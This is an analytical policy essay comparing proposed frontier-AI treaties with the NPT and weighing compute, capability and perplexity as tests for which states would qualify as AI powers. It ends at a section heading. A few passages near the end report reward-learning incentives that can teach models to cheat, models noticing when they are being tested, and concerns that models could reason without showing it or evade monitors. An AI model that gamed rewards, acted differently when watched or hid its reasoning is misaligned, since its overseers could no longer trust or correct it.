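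The United States and China also have power over other parties' training. MIRI's *Summary* confirms that American and Chinese inspectors must both be on site and approve a monitored run before it can start. A French laboratory planning a run of 10²³ FLOP would need consent from Washington and Beijing, but France would have no say over an American run of the same size. The rule also restrains the two leaders, since an American company would need a Chinese inspector's approval.

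Inspections of suspected secret sites would require the Council's consensus, so the United States or China could block one on its own territory. This exemption is limited, because routine monitoring would still cover American and Chinese chips, whereas the NPT requires no safeguards in the five nuclear-weapon states. Each country would also run its own verification effort, with access to everything the technical body learns.

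Parties could normally buy AI chips from one another. Buying the machines that make chips would require the Council's consensus, based on its assessment of the risk that the buyer might divert them or leave the agreement. A single Council member could therefore stop India from buying equipment for a chip factory, even if India followed every rule.

Non-parties would fare much worse, since parties would normally refuse to sell them chips or chip-making machines. A party that wanted to leave would have to give twelve months' notice, then surrender or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment. The NPT requires much less notice and lets a departing state keep its reactors. The draft also allows parties to use force, as a last resort, against any state trying to build superintelligence, whether or not it had joined. Staying out would therefore not free a government from the rules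 in the way it freed India from Article II of the NPT.

Only the Council can amend the agreement, and an amendment takes effect once the Council's members agree, apparently even for parties that oppose it. Parties outside the Council may attend a review conference every three years and send the Council recommendations, which it need not adopt. The NPT gives ordinary parties more protection because its amendments bind only the states that ratify them.

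None of the fifteen articles is about how a state joins later. Scher and colleagues want nearly every country in the coalition, and expect reluctant countries to join because of access to chips, pressure from the two leaders and, if necessary, sanctions. They suggest that Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, could declare itself bound without becoming a party, as it has done with the NPT.

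Joining the Council would be harder. The draft calls the United States and China its "initial" members, and the commentary mentions adding states with significant power or leverage over AI development. But it sets no test for this, and a fundamental change to the governance structure requires an amendment, so either founder could keep a newcomer out. The Council's membership is formally more open than the NPT's list of five nuclear-weapon states, but it would probably be no easier to join.

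Scher and colleagues compare their Council to "the NPT's Board of Governors", presumably meaning the IAEA's. The comparison is loose, because most of that Board's members are elected and none has a veto.

### The same ceiling with fifteen seats

A second draft sets the same ceiling but has very different voting rules. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. Every party would have one vote in a conference that sets overall policy and the budget. A fifteen-member Executive Council would have five permanent members and ten elected for two-year terms.

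The permanent seats would go to the UN Security Council's five permanent members, a list of named states that dates from 1945. Britain, France and Russia would get seats for reasons unrelated to AI, while South Korea and the Netherlands, both essential to chip production, would have to win election. The five would have no veto. Most decisions would need a simple majority, or eight votes if all fifteen members take part, so the ten elected members could outvote the five.

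Article XIV in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* goes to the opposite extreme from the MIRI agreement's amendment rule. Any party may propose an amendment, but a third of the parties must support considering it, and a single negative vote defeats it. A latecomer could veto amendments from the day it joined. With 190 parties, the articles would be almost impossible to change.

The thresholds in the articles could still change quickly, as they would need to. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen to a third of its previous level each year. If that continued for two years, a run at the 10²⁴ FLOP limit could achieve what had taken 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP at the start. Both drafts therefore let the director change a threshold immediately, for thirty days, when delay would be dangerous. After that, the Council must approve the change,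 by consensus of its two members in one draft and by a majority of its fifteen members in the other.

So the need for speed does not explain why only two states should be able to amend the MIRI agreement. Its drafters say a small Council makes the agreement more responsive, but their political argument is better. They estimate that an American pause might gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries without global enforcement might last a couple of years before someone else caught up. An agreement would therefore need both countries, and they may not join without a veto.

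### A date that sorts models

Both drafts use a cut-off date to classify AI models rather than states. If a developer made a model before the agreement entered into force, any further training of it counts as "post-training" and is limited to 10²³ FLOP. The model may stay in use, however large it is. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025.

Once the agreement was in force, nobody could lawfully train another model of that size without a special exemption. A company that had finished in time would keep a model that later competitors could not build. The draft's cut-off date is still in the future, so it creates an incentive that the NPT's drafters avoided. Any developer who expected the agreement would have a reason to complete the largest possible training run before it began.

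The advantage would be smaller for models with published parameters, because anyone can copy them. It would be considerable for closed models, and the leading ones are American. Negotiators could reduce the rush by announcing early in the talks that the cut-off for models is a date already past, as American fishery councils do with their control dates. They would then have to decide how to treat models finished after that date.

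### Chips for states that qualify

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, proposes an International AI Agency that would set safeguards for frontier training (*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, 2024, posted online in July 2025). States in his Secure Chips Agreement, which he describes as an NPT for AI, would export large quantities of the most advanced chips only to countries that followed those safeguards.

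Belfield copies the NPT's supply rule in Article III, not the classes in Article IX. The proposed agreement uses a standing criterion, since a country that fails can come into compliance and ask the participating states to reassess it, and a country that passes can later lose access. The NPT's nuclear-weapon states, by contrast, had to qualify only once. Belfield points out that chips go out of date within months or years and are hard to stockpile, so a state would have to keep qualifying to keep up.

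Belfield notes that the most important firms in the supply chain are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, so only a small group needs to participate actively in the agreement. That makes it easier to start than a treaty with 190 parties, but a handful of suppliers could then decide who had passed the assessment. The outline has no voting or amendment rules to stop them from shutting out a qualified state, which the Antarctic Treaty's members can also do.

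Belfield concedes that critics could attack the agreement, like the NPT, for creating an unfair divide. He names Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates as large chip importers that might resent it. On China, he answers that existing export controls block its access to chips, while the agreement would offer a way to regain it. This is a fair point about the rule, though he also thinks an agency of American allies, without China, is more likely.

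The same paper proposes that a partnership led by the United States and its allies carry out frontier training runs. If governments adopted both ideas, a state that met every safeguard could import chips under the standing criterion, but it could take part in frontier training runs only as a member of the partnership.

### Limits without classes of states

The Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which Scholefield and colleagues proposed in March 2025, does not privilege any class of states. AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would set a training compute threshold above which every model would need audits. If the institutes found an unacceptable risk, the state concerned would have to ensure that development paused. The rule would ideally cover military as well as civilian models. Scholefield and colleagues think the treaty must include the United States and China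 to be effective, but they give neither a special vote.

Some inequality would remain, because only some countries have such an institute. When the proposal appeared, Britain, the United States, Japan, Singapore, France, Canada and the European Union had one or something similar. China had no official national institute, though researchers had identified five Chinese bodies that did the same work between them. Institutes might also be able to examine the most sensitive details only of models developed in their own countries, and would then have to trust one another's results. A country without an institute would have to rely on the judgement of others. Scholefield and colleagues discuss regional institutes as one remedy for states that lack the money or expertise. Their recommendations do not cover voting, amendment or accession.

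Some earlier proposals would reserve the largest training runs for an institution instead of a group of states. Tolga Bilge's draft treaty, for example, would let only a joint international laboratory train models above 10²³ FLOP and would ban training above 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The dispute over privilege would then concern control of the laboratory's board. Scholefield and colleagues reject an exemption for an international institute. Another proposal, by Robert Trager and others, would certify states that meet international standards and require them to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified states. This is a standing criterion, much like Belfield's.

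In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, published by the law and policy site Just Security, Martin and Kelly (2026) also argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both leading states, the United States and China. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, they add that governments can constrain the development and deployment of frontier AI in ways that allow verification, reporting and independent audits. Such constraints can apply to every state alike, so the argument does not require a class of states fixed by a cut-off date. But it concerns only two countries' incentives, so it does not settle what rights other countries should have.

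The table compares the four proposals by the rules that matter most to a state outside the leading group.

| | MIRI agreement | Companion draft to the book | Secure Chips Agreement | Conditional AI Safety Treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on training | Same for all parties | Same for all parties | Set by safeguards | Same for all parties |
| How it sorts states | Named list of two, and party status | Named list of five, and party status | Standing criterion | Party status |
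| Who decides | The two, by consensus | Elected and permanent members, mostly by majority | Participating states, with an agency's help | AI safety institutes |
| Who can amend | The two | All parties, each with a veto | Not specified | Not specified |
| A latecomer's position | Bound by the rules, no vote | One vote, a veto on amendments and a chance of election | Gets chips once it complies | Not specified |
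| Cut-off date for states | None | None | None | None |

### Three tiers of countries

The United States has already sorted countries for AI purposes without a treaty. In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, an export regulation that put every other country into one of three tiers.

| Tier | Countries | Access to advanced American AI chips |
|---|---|---|
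| First | 18 allies and partners, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan | Almost unrestricted |
| Second | Most of the world, including India, Israel, Poland, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates | Capped, with exceptions for small orders and approved operators |
| Third | China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and others under American arms embargoes | Effectively none |

The normal cap for a second-tier country was 790 million units of processing performance up to the end of 2027. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, counts for 15,824 units, so the cap was about 50,000 chips. The largest data centres each hold more than twice that many. The rule also restricted exporting the parameters of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

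This was a named list that only loosely followed existing alliances. Ten members of the European Union were in the first tier and seventeen in the second. Poland, a NATO member, ranked with countries that had no alliance with the United States. A second-tier government could raise its cap by making security commitments to Washington, but there was no formula for moving it into the first tier.

The Trump administration announced the rule's repeal on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of it. The tiers had lasted four months. The Commerce Department objected, among other things, that the rule would have downgraded dozens of countries to "second-tier status". Governments without nuclear weapons had made much the same complaint about the NPT in the 1960s, but this time it came from the government that had written the list. The repeal also shows how easily one government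 can change a list that it wrote alone.

### Invitations and exceptions

Since then Washington has relied more on deals with individual governments and on a group called Pax Silica. The State Department launched it in December 2025 to secure the supply chain for AI, from minerals to chips and data centres. Japan, South Korea, Britain, Australia, Israel and Singapore were among the first to sign its declaration. India signed later, in February 2026.

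Pax Silica is a named list of states that can grow by invitation, with no cut-off date or technical threshold for membership. A government joins by signing the declaration, but in practice it needs Washington's goodwill to do so, and a state that Washington does not want has no criterion to appeal to. This arrangement suited India well. It waited a little over two months to join, compared with 34 years for its exemption from the nuclear suppliers' rule.

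American controls also apply to AI models themselves. *How the US and China Can Step Back From the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) describes a "de-facto licensing regime" in which American officials use export controls to decide which models to open to the public, which to limit to approved users, and which to ban. In June 2026, a restriction limited foreign access to a model made by the American company Anthropic, and India received an assurance.

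A restriction of this kind separates the country that controls a model from all the others. An assurance to one government is then an exception for a named country, like the one the Nuclear Suppliers Group made for India in 2008. It sets no general rule that Pakistan or Brazil could cite to ask for the same treatment. It is also less secure than membership of a class defined in a treaty, because whoever gave it can usually withdraw it without anyone else's consent.

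In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, probably with its headquarters in Shanghai, which China has presented as a way to share the technology with developing countries. The proposal appeals to states because they would join as parties instead of waiting for a place in an American tier. Party status would not guarantee equality, since the organisation's host and largest contributor may have a great deal of informal influence.

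The two governments were just as far apart at the UN. In September 2025 White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told the Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI, while China endorsed multilateral oversight. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* describes this as a reversal of their roles two years earlier. In *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, Werbach (2025) expects China's influence in international organisations to grow as a result, but warns that the organisations may come to matter less. If they do, a seat in Shanghai could have little value, even if it were easy to get.

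### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in Lima that a human, not an AI system, must control any decision to use a nuclear weapon. This narrow agreement was the starting point for the 2026 talks. China Focus' prize essay *The Window Before the Workarounds* treats it as something to build on, partly because only about two dozen laboratories in the two countries are at the frontier of AI.

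President Trump met Xi in Beijing in May 2026, and the two governments planned further talks for September. According to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026), fear of catastrophe had by then put AI at the top of the leaders' agenda. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, did not expect a treaty but urged both sides to discuss how to moderate the speed of AI development.

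The September summit produced a dialogue on AI between the United States and China and a channel for dealing with AI incidents, according to a U.S. announcement reported by Axios in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Neither restricts what a company may train or gives other countries a place in the discussion.

Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but gave no details, as the columnist Catherine Thorbecke noted in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The Chinese account said that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Both phrases could describe almost any policy, including each government's existing one.

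The most specific claim came from the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026), no written statement released after the talks contained that agreement. Such an agreement would go well beyond the Lima accord, which covered only nuclear weapons but which both governments had put in writing.

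## Where an AI cut-off could fall and which states would qualify

An AI treaty that copied the NPT would need its own version of "manufactured and exploded". It might define a frontier-AI state as one that trained a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP before 1 January 2025. The NPT's explosion test left little to argue about, but a compute test would need rules for when a company's model counts as a state's and which stages of training to add up. Developers can also use a large model to produce training data for a small one, so the drafters would have to decide whether the large model's compute counts toward the small one's total.

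### Four candidate tests

Training compute has the advantage that laws already use it. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use 10²⁶ FLOP to decide which models their strictest duties cover, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 on figures Anthropic released that December.

A compute test of status can be cheap to pass, though. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, puts the training compute of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP and quotes the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying it cost "a few $10M's to train". Most governments could afford that if they could get the chips. The model wouldn't have to work well, because the test would count only the operations used to train it, whereas the Non-Proliferation Treaty required a state to have exploded a nuclear device.

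A capability score would measure what a model can do, but single benchmarks quickly stop being useful. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4% three years later. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93%, according to Understanding AI, and companies have stopped reporting MMLU scores. The Epoch Capabilities Index stays useful for longer because it combines many benchmarks into one scale. But the best score on it has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, so a score that only one company can reach today may be common in two years.

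Chips are physical, so inspectors can count a state's stock of them. An Nvidia H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second at the precision common in training, and might sustain 40% of that. At that rate, 50,000 H100s would take about 58 days to complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP. The short-lived American export rule of 2025 would have allowed a second-tier country roughly that many chips. Scher and colleagues would require monitoring for any group of more than 16 H100s or their equivalent. Their limit works for finding hidden chips but would be far too low for identifying leading states, since 16 H100s would need about 50 years for a run of even 10²⁵ FLOP.

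The number of chips in a country also shows little about who uses them. An American company can fill a data centre in the Gulf with its own chips, and a customer in a third country can rent them over the internet. The same chips can run finished models for the public or train new ones. There is no complete public count of chips by country, so a list of qualifying states would be guesswork.

The remaining candidate, hosting a frontier developer, depends on how "frontier" is defined. If it means having made the best model in the world, the class may have one member, because Epoch AI attributes every model at the top of its index since 2023 to the United States. Any looser definition, such as having a developer close to the top, requires someone to judge how close it must be. The IAEA's Board has had that problem with "most advanced" since the agency was founded in 1957.

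### Two compute thresholds on three dates

Compute is the only one of the four tests with enough public data for a worked example, though that data is patchy. Epoch AI's list, which runs to about mid-2025, has 33 models that it thinks used at least 10²⁵ FLOP. The list does not give countries or release dates, so the tables below use each developer's home country and the date it released the model.

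| Threshold | 1 January 2025 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027, on data to December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | United States, China, France, Saudi Arabia; Britain if Google DeepMind counts as British | The same five, possibly others | The same five, possibly others |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | None known | United States; Britain uncertain | United States; China and Britain uncertain |

A later cut-off date can only add states, because a state that has trained a model above the threshold cannot undo it. Raising the threshold can only reduce the number that qualify. Depending on the date and threshold negotiators pick, the class could contain anywhere from no states to five or more. By contrast, any date between 1964 and 1974 would have given the NPT the same five nuclear-weapon states.

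The class is empty on 1 January 2025, but a cut-off a few weeks later could have included the United States. Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok-3 in February 2025, and Epoch estimates that its training took 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Much of that training presumably took place in 2024, so the United States might have qualified by 1 January if the clause required only a sufficient number of operations rather than a finished model. The only other model on Epoch's list with an estimate above 10²⁶ is Claude Opus 4, and Epoch calls that figure speculative.

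At the lower threshold, which states qualify depends on how accurate the compute estimates are. Epoch has a method for inferring a model's compute from its benchmark scores. When Epoch tested it on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Not every figure below comes from that method, but dividing each by 2.2 shows which states would still qualify if their figures were too high by that factor.

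| State | Model released before 2025 | Estimate (FLOP) | Estimate divided by 2.2 | Still above 10²⁵? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Llama 3.1-405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | Yes |
| China | GLM-4-Plus | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | 1.6 × 10²⁵ | Yes |
| Britain, if DeepMind is British | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 2.3 × 10²⁵ | Yes |
| France | Mistral Large 2 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 0.95 × 10²⁵ | No |
| Saudi Arabia | Aramco Metabrain AI | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 0.5 × 10²⁵ | No |

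Only the United States and China would qualify regardless of errors in the compute estimates or how models are assigned to countries. Saudi Arabia would be a founding AI power because its state oil company trained one model that probably just crossed the line, while Japan, South Korea and Israel would be left out. The count may also miss models that crossed the line, since Epoch lists another 22 that it believes fell below 10²⁵ FLOP but cannot confidently rule out.

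China clears the lower line with less famous models from Zhipu, ByteDance and Huawei. DeepSeek-R1, which convinced much of the world in January 2025 that China was catching up, falls below the line because it took only about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, according to Scher and colleagues.

For a 2027 cut-off, the hard question is whether China has passed 10²⁶ FLOP. The Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, in July 2026. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so a model that used all of those parameters for every token would pass 10²⁶ FLOP after about 6 trillion tokens. But very large models often use only a small part of their parameters for each token. If Kimi K3 used a twentieth of them, it would need about 119 trillion tokens. Nobody outside the company can tell whether it passed 10²⁶ FLOP without knowing the number of active parameters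 and the amount of training text.

National totals don't settle the question either. Poleg, using Epoch's records up to August 2026, finds that the United States and China account for nearly all estimated training compute among frontier models. This suggests that no third country has become a large producer, but one could still have a single model at 10²⁵ FLOP, about 2% of the compute used to train Grok-3.

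### How far ahead the United States is

Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen months. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, July 2026) also uses seven months, but it takes the number from an earlier source, probably Epoch's estimate, so the two should not count as separate measurements.

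Newer comparisons suggest a shorter lead, at least among released models. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, have lagged the best closed ones by four months on average (Epoch AI puts the gap at eight points). Most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese and most of the leading closed ones are American, so this gap is a fair but inexact stand-in for the national one. At 14 points a year, gaining eight points would take nearly seven months, so the lag in months depends heavily on how fast the frontier is moving.

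*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 ranked third on another index the day after its announcement, behind Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol. Kimi K3 beat Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot chose to publish. The best American and Chinese models differ by 2.7% in Stanford's AI Index for 2026, according to Caixin Global (2026). A percentage like that can make a lead look trivial, especially on tests where both countries' models get nearly perfect scores, so the lag in months is probably the better guide. A reasonable range for released models is four to seven months.

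With a lead that short, a small change in the cut-off date could change which states qualify. Suppose a treaty admitted states whose developers had reached 150 points on Epoch's index, the level of OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025. China would have reached that level in December 2025 with the smallest lag on record, in March 2026 with the average lag, and in October 2026 with the largest. A cut-off of 1 January 2026 would therefore have admitted China only with the smallest lag, while one a year later would have admitted it in all three cases. The NPT took almost three years to go from the first American draft to a text open for signature. A dated AI test that excluded China would probably be out of date before anyone signed the treaty, and a treaty without China would achieve little.

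The lead in unreleased models may be larger. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic's strongest internal model in November 2026 scored 186.3 on Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2, the company's best released model. At 14 points a year, that difference equals about six months of progress. Chinese developers may also be holding back models but have published no comparable figures.

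### What a nuclear test had and a training run lacks

A training run produces nothing like the fallout or seismic signal of a nuclear test. It uses a lot of electricity, but so does a data centre serving customers, and only the developer's files record the number of operations.

Disclosures in late 2026 showed how little outsiders knew about AI laboratories' models. On 4 December, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish revealed that most of the Claude models released that year, including models that advanced the frontier, had taken less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and some much less. Outsiders had generally guessed too high, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Laboratories usually keep such figures secret for competitive reasons. Anthropic also had unreleased internal models from August, September and November, and OpenAI had at least one.

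Shaker's loophole for secret tests, which was hypothetical for nuclear weapons, would therefore be a common problem for AI. A company could announce in 2028 that it had passed the threshold in 2024, and its government could then claim a place in the class. Inspectors would have to rely on old computer records kept by the claimant. Outside evaluators could help in future, and Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to let some of them work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. However, these promises cover only two American firms and would not help with a cut-off date that has already passed.

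The second missing element is a state as the actor, since private companies trained most of the models in the tables. Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* assigns each model to the location of its authors' main organisation. That is clear enough for a company with one office, but Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London and an American owner. Epoch AI's tables don't assign its models to a country consistently. One lists Gemini 3 Pro under the United Kingdom, while another lists Gemini 3.5 Flash under the United States.

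Splitting the credit for a model between countries could leave none of them qualifying. Poleg's chart divides a multinational model's compute equally among its countries, which makes sense for a chart because it avoids double counting. In a treaty, a British-American model of 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP would then give each country 0.75 × 10²⁵, and neither would qualify. If credit went instead to the country where the chips are, a French company training a model in Norway could make Norway an AI power. The 1982 seabed resolution did set a rule, which required a company to be sponsored by a state whose nationality it held or that effectively controlled it. Under that rule, Britain could claim DeepMind by nationality and the United States could claim it by control.

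Unlike a warhead, an AI model can be copied. Any government can download Llama 3.1-405B, which took an American company about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. If states qualified by having trained such a model, a government that downloaded one would be excluded despite having much the same system as a member. If they qualified by possessing one, every state with enough chips to run it would be admitted. Epoch does not count modified versions of a large model separately, and a treaty would probably have to do the same. Otherwise, a state could qualify by doing a small amount of extra training on someone else's model. Theft is harder to deal with, because a state that stole a closed model could use it but could not mention it when applying for membership.

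The last difference is that a fixed threshold of training compute would correspond to more ability every year, whereas a bomb like the one dropped on Hiroshima would destroy as much of a city today as it did in 1945. At the rate of progress that Scher and colleagues cite, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP at the start of 2027 would match one of 9 × 10²⁵ at the start of 2025. The lower line in the membership table would then represent almost as much ability as the upper line did two years earlier.

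Anthropic's figures are consistent with this. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026), by the company's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, also discusses compute. 机器之心 reports his view that a developer may be able to stay at the frontier without any single run above 10²⁶ FLOP. Since June 2026 Anthropic has wanted the legal threshold for large developers lowered to 10²⁵ FLOP. That would keep a domestic law useful, because a legislature can lower the number again later. But if the parties to a treaty lowered the number for a cut-off date already past, they would be admitting new members.

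On the forum LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) called the disclosure really bad news for agreements that verify compute, because clusters too small for anyone to monitor might soon be able to train dangerous models. The user Vladimir Nesov replied that McCandlish had said "most" models, so the largest, such as Mythos and Fable, could have used more. Nesov guesses that Fable 5 used 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If that is right, a 10²⁶ line still covers the very largest models for now.

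### The dispute over perplexity

If compute is a poor proxy, an alternative is to measure the model's ability directly. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. He proposed it for limits that AI companies would accept for themselves, not for classifying states. But any treaty that needed a single number for a model's ability would have to consider it.

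To calculate perplexity, a tester gives the model text that it has not seen and records the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next. The average of the logarithms of those probabilities, with the sign reversed, is the log-perplexity, also called the loss:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(token)

Here N is the number of tokens and p the probability the model gives to each. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a log-perplexity of about 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better, and developers measure it after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict a huge body of text. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, it practises tasks such as programming and is rewarded for good results.

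Pachocki expects new transformative abilities once log-perplexity on OpenAI's test reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. Under the proposal, companies would agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until they met a set milestone for understanding and monitoring AI. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the passage at length.

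That window may be close. OpenAI published results for 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis by the testing organisation METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. OpenAI's best internal model scored 0.732 in November. At the faster rate, the best score would reach 0.70 in roughly two and a half months. A trend less than a year old is unreliable, but a first state could qualify under a treaty line at 0.70 during a single round of talks.

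Kaplan answered on 4 December. He welcomed the data, published Anthropic's own, and agreed that loss is an excellent research tool. He objected to using it as a limit mainly because it misses everything that happens in reinforcement learning. The figures below, which 机器之心 reports from his article, use OpenAI's loss and Anthropic's version of the capability index.

| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity after pretraining | Capability score |
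|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which is much more capable. If the same limit decided which states qualified, it would have admitted the country that made GPT-4.5 and rejected one that had only o3. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little on this measure, although almost three years separate them.

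Kaplan also argues that developers could easily make the number look worse. They could change how training winds down, or add other goals to it, without weakening the finished product. Customers don't pay for low loss, so a company would lose almost nothing by doing this. To get a bad score on a broad capability index, however, it would have to sell a worse model or lie about it.

A treaty that gave privileges to states with the best models would reverse this incentive. Governments would want their models to show a low loss, and the easiest way to achieve that would be to train them on the test text. Someone would have to keep that text secret from every applicant. The choice of text would also affect the results, since a sample of English prose would favour American models over Chinese ones, and OpenAI's sample of its own code would favour OpenAI.

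Kaplan's remaining objection is about safety. If companies could not improve pretraining, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to cheat. In Anthropic's automated tests of four recent models, those with stronger pretraining had lower misbehaviour scores, from 3.19 for the smallest, Haiku 5.5, down to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was also the most likely of the four to notice that it was being tested. He concedes OpenAI's opposing worry, that models with stronger pretraining can do more reasoning without showing it, but thinks monitors will improve along with the models.

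Comparing models from different companies is harder than comparing one company's models, because companies split words into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a word equally well, with a total loss of 1.2. If one treats the word as a single token and the other splits it into one and a half on average, their losses per token are 1.2 and 0.8. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so its models look better than they are on this measure. OpenAI employees replied, correctly, that adjusting for this is not difficult, since one can divide by characters instead of tokens. But states competing for a legal status would presumably dispute the adjustment.

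Even a well-measured perplexity threshold would correspond to more capable models over time, though more slowly than the frontier advances. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimates that open-weight models with the same perplexity gain capability about 52% as fast as the best open-weight models overall, with a margin of 35% to 75%.

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add three other measures: the finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. This is sensible for companies deciding when to slow down, since they can weigh the measures against one another as they go. But under a cut-off date, each state either qualifies or doesn't. With four measures instead of one, some states would pass two and fail two, and a committee would have to decide whether they qualified.

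## Would a dated class of AI powers entrench the hierarchy or stabilise it?

The answer depends on what states outside the class give up and whether states inside it give up the same thing. A treaty with a cut-off date could take at least three forms.

Under a reserved frontier, the states that qualified by the date keep developing more capable AI while every other party stops. The NPT is closest to this form, since its five nuclear-weapon states kept building warheads. Under a standstill, every party stops at the level it had reached by that date, much as the 1922 naval treaty held five fleets near their existing strengths. Under a common ceiling, every party may develop up to the same limit, and the date decides only which founders get special votes. The MIRI draft comes close to a common ceiling, although it names its two founders instead of setting a date.

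### How the gap would change

The frontier has recently advanced by 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index. At that pace, China, which is seven months behind on average, trails by roughly 8 points (14 × 7/12). *The AI accord leaves weapons out* (Mahmood, 2026) puts Russia as much as four years behind the United States and China, so it may trail by as much as 56 points.

The table shows how far each state would trail the leader if every state free to develop gained 14 points a year, the limits worked perfectly, and nobody copied or stole a model. The common ceiling in the table is the leader's level on the day the treaty starts.

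| Form of treaty | Seven months behind: start | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 5 years | Four years behind: start | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treaty | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 56 | 56 |
| Reserved frontier | 8 | 22 | 36 | 78 | 56 | 126 |
| Standstill | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 56 | 56 |
| Common ceiling | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 56 | 0 |

The rows for no treaty and for a standstill contain the same numbers, but a standstill turns a short delay into a permanent difference. A state seven months behind reaches the leader's present level in seven months if there is no treaty, but never reaches it under a standstill.

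Steady progress is the most doubtful assumption. The columnist Ajay Kumar warns in *Ahimsa against extinction* (Business Standard, 2026) that AI may soon improve itself faster than researchers can understand or control. Suppose that under a reserved frontier the leader gained 14 points in the first year, 28 in the second and 56 in the third. An 8-point gap would then grow to 106 points after three years, compared with 50 if the leader gained a steady 14 points a year.

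The limits would also not completely stop the excluded states from advancing because, as Finke notes, better data and methods keep improving models even under a cap on training compute. If those improvements alone gave the excluded states 7 points a year, the gap under a reserved frontier would be 43 points after five years instead of 78, though it would still be growing.

The zeros in the last row are optimistic, because permission to develop up to a ceiling doesn't provide the means. Sundeep Waslekar, in *India’s AI Gambit*, expects capital, energy, hardware and talent to hold India back more than any limit on compute would. The gap also wouldn't fully close if the leaders kept older models that exceeded the new limit, as both MIRI-linked drafts allow. If the ceiling were 20 points below the leader's best model, a state starting 56 points behind could make up only 36 points.

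### The case for stability

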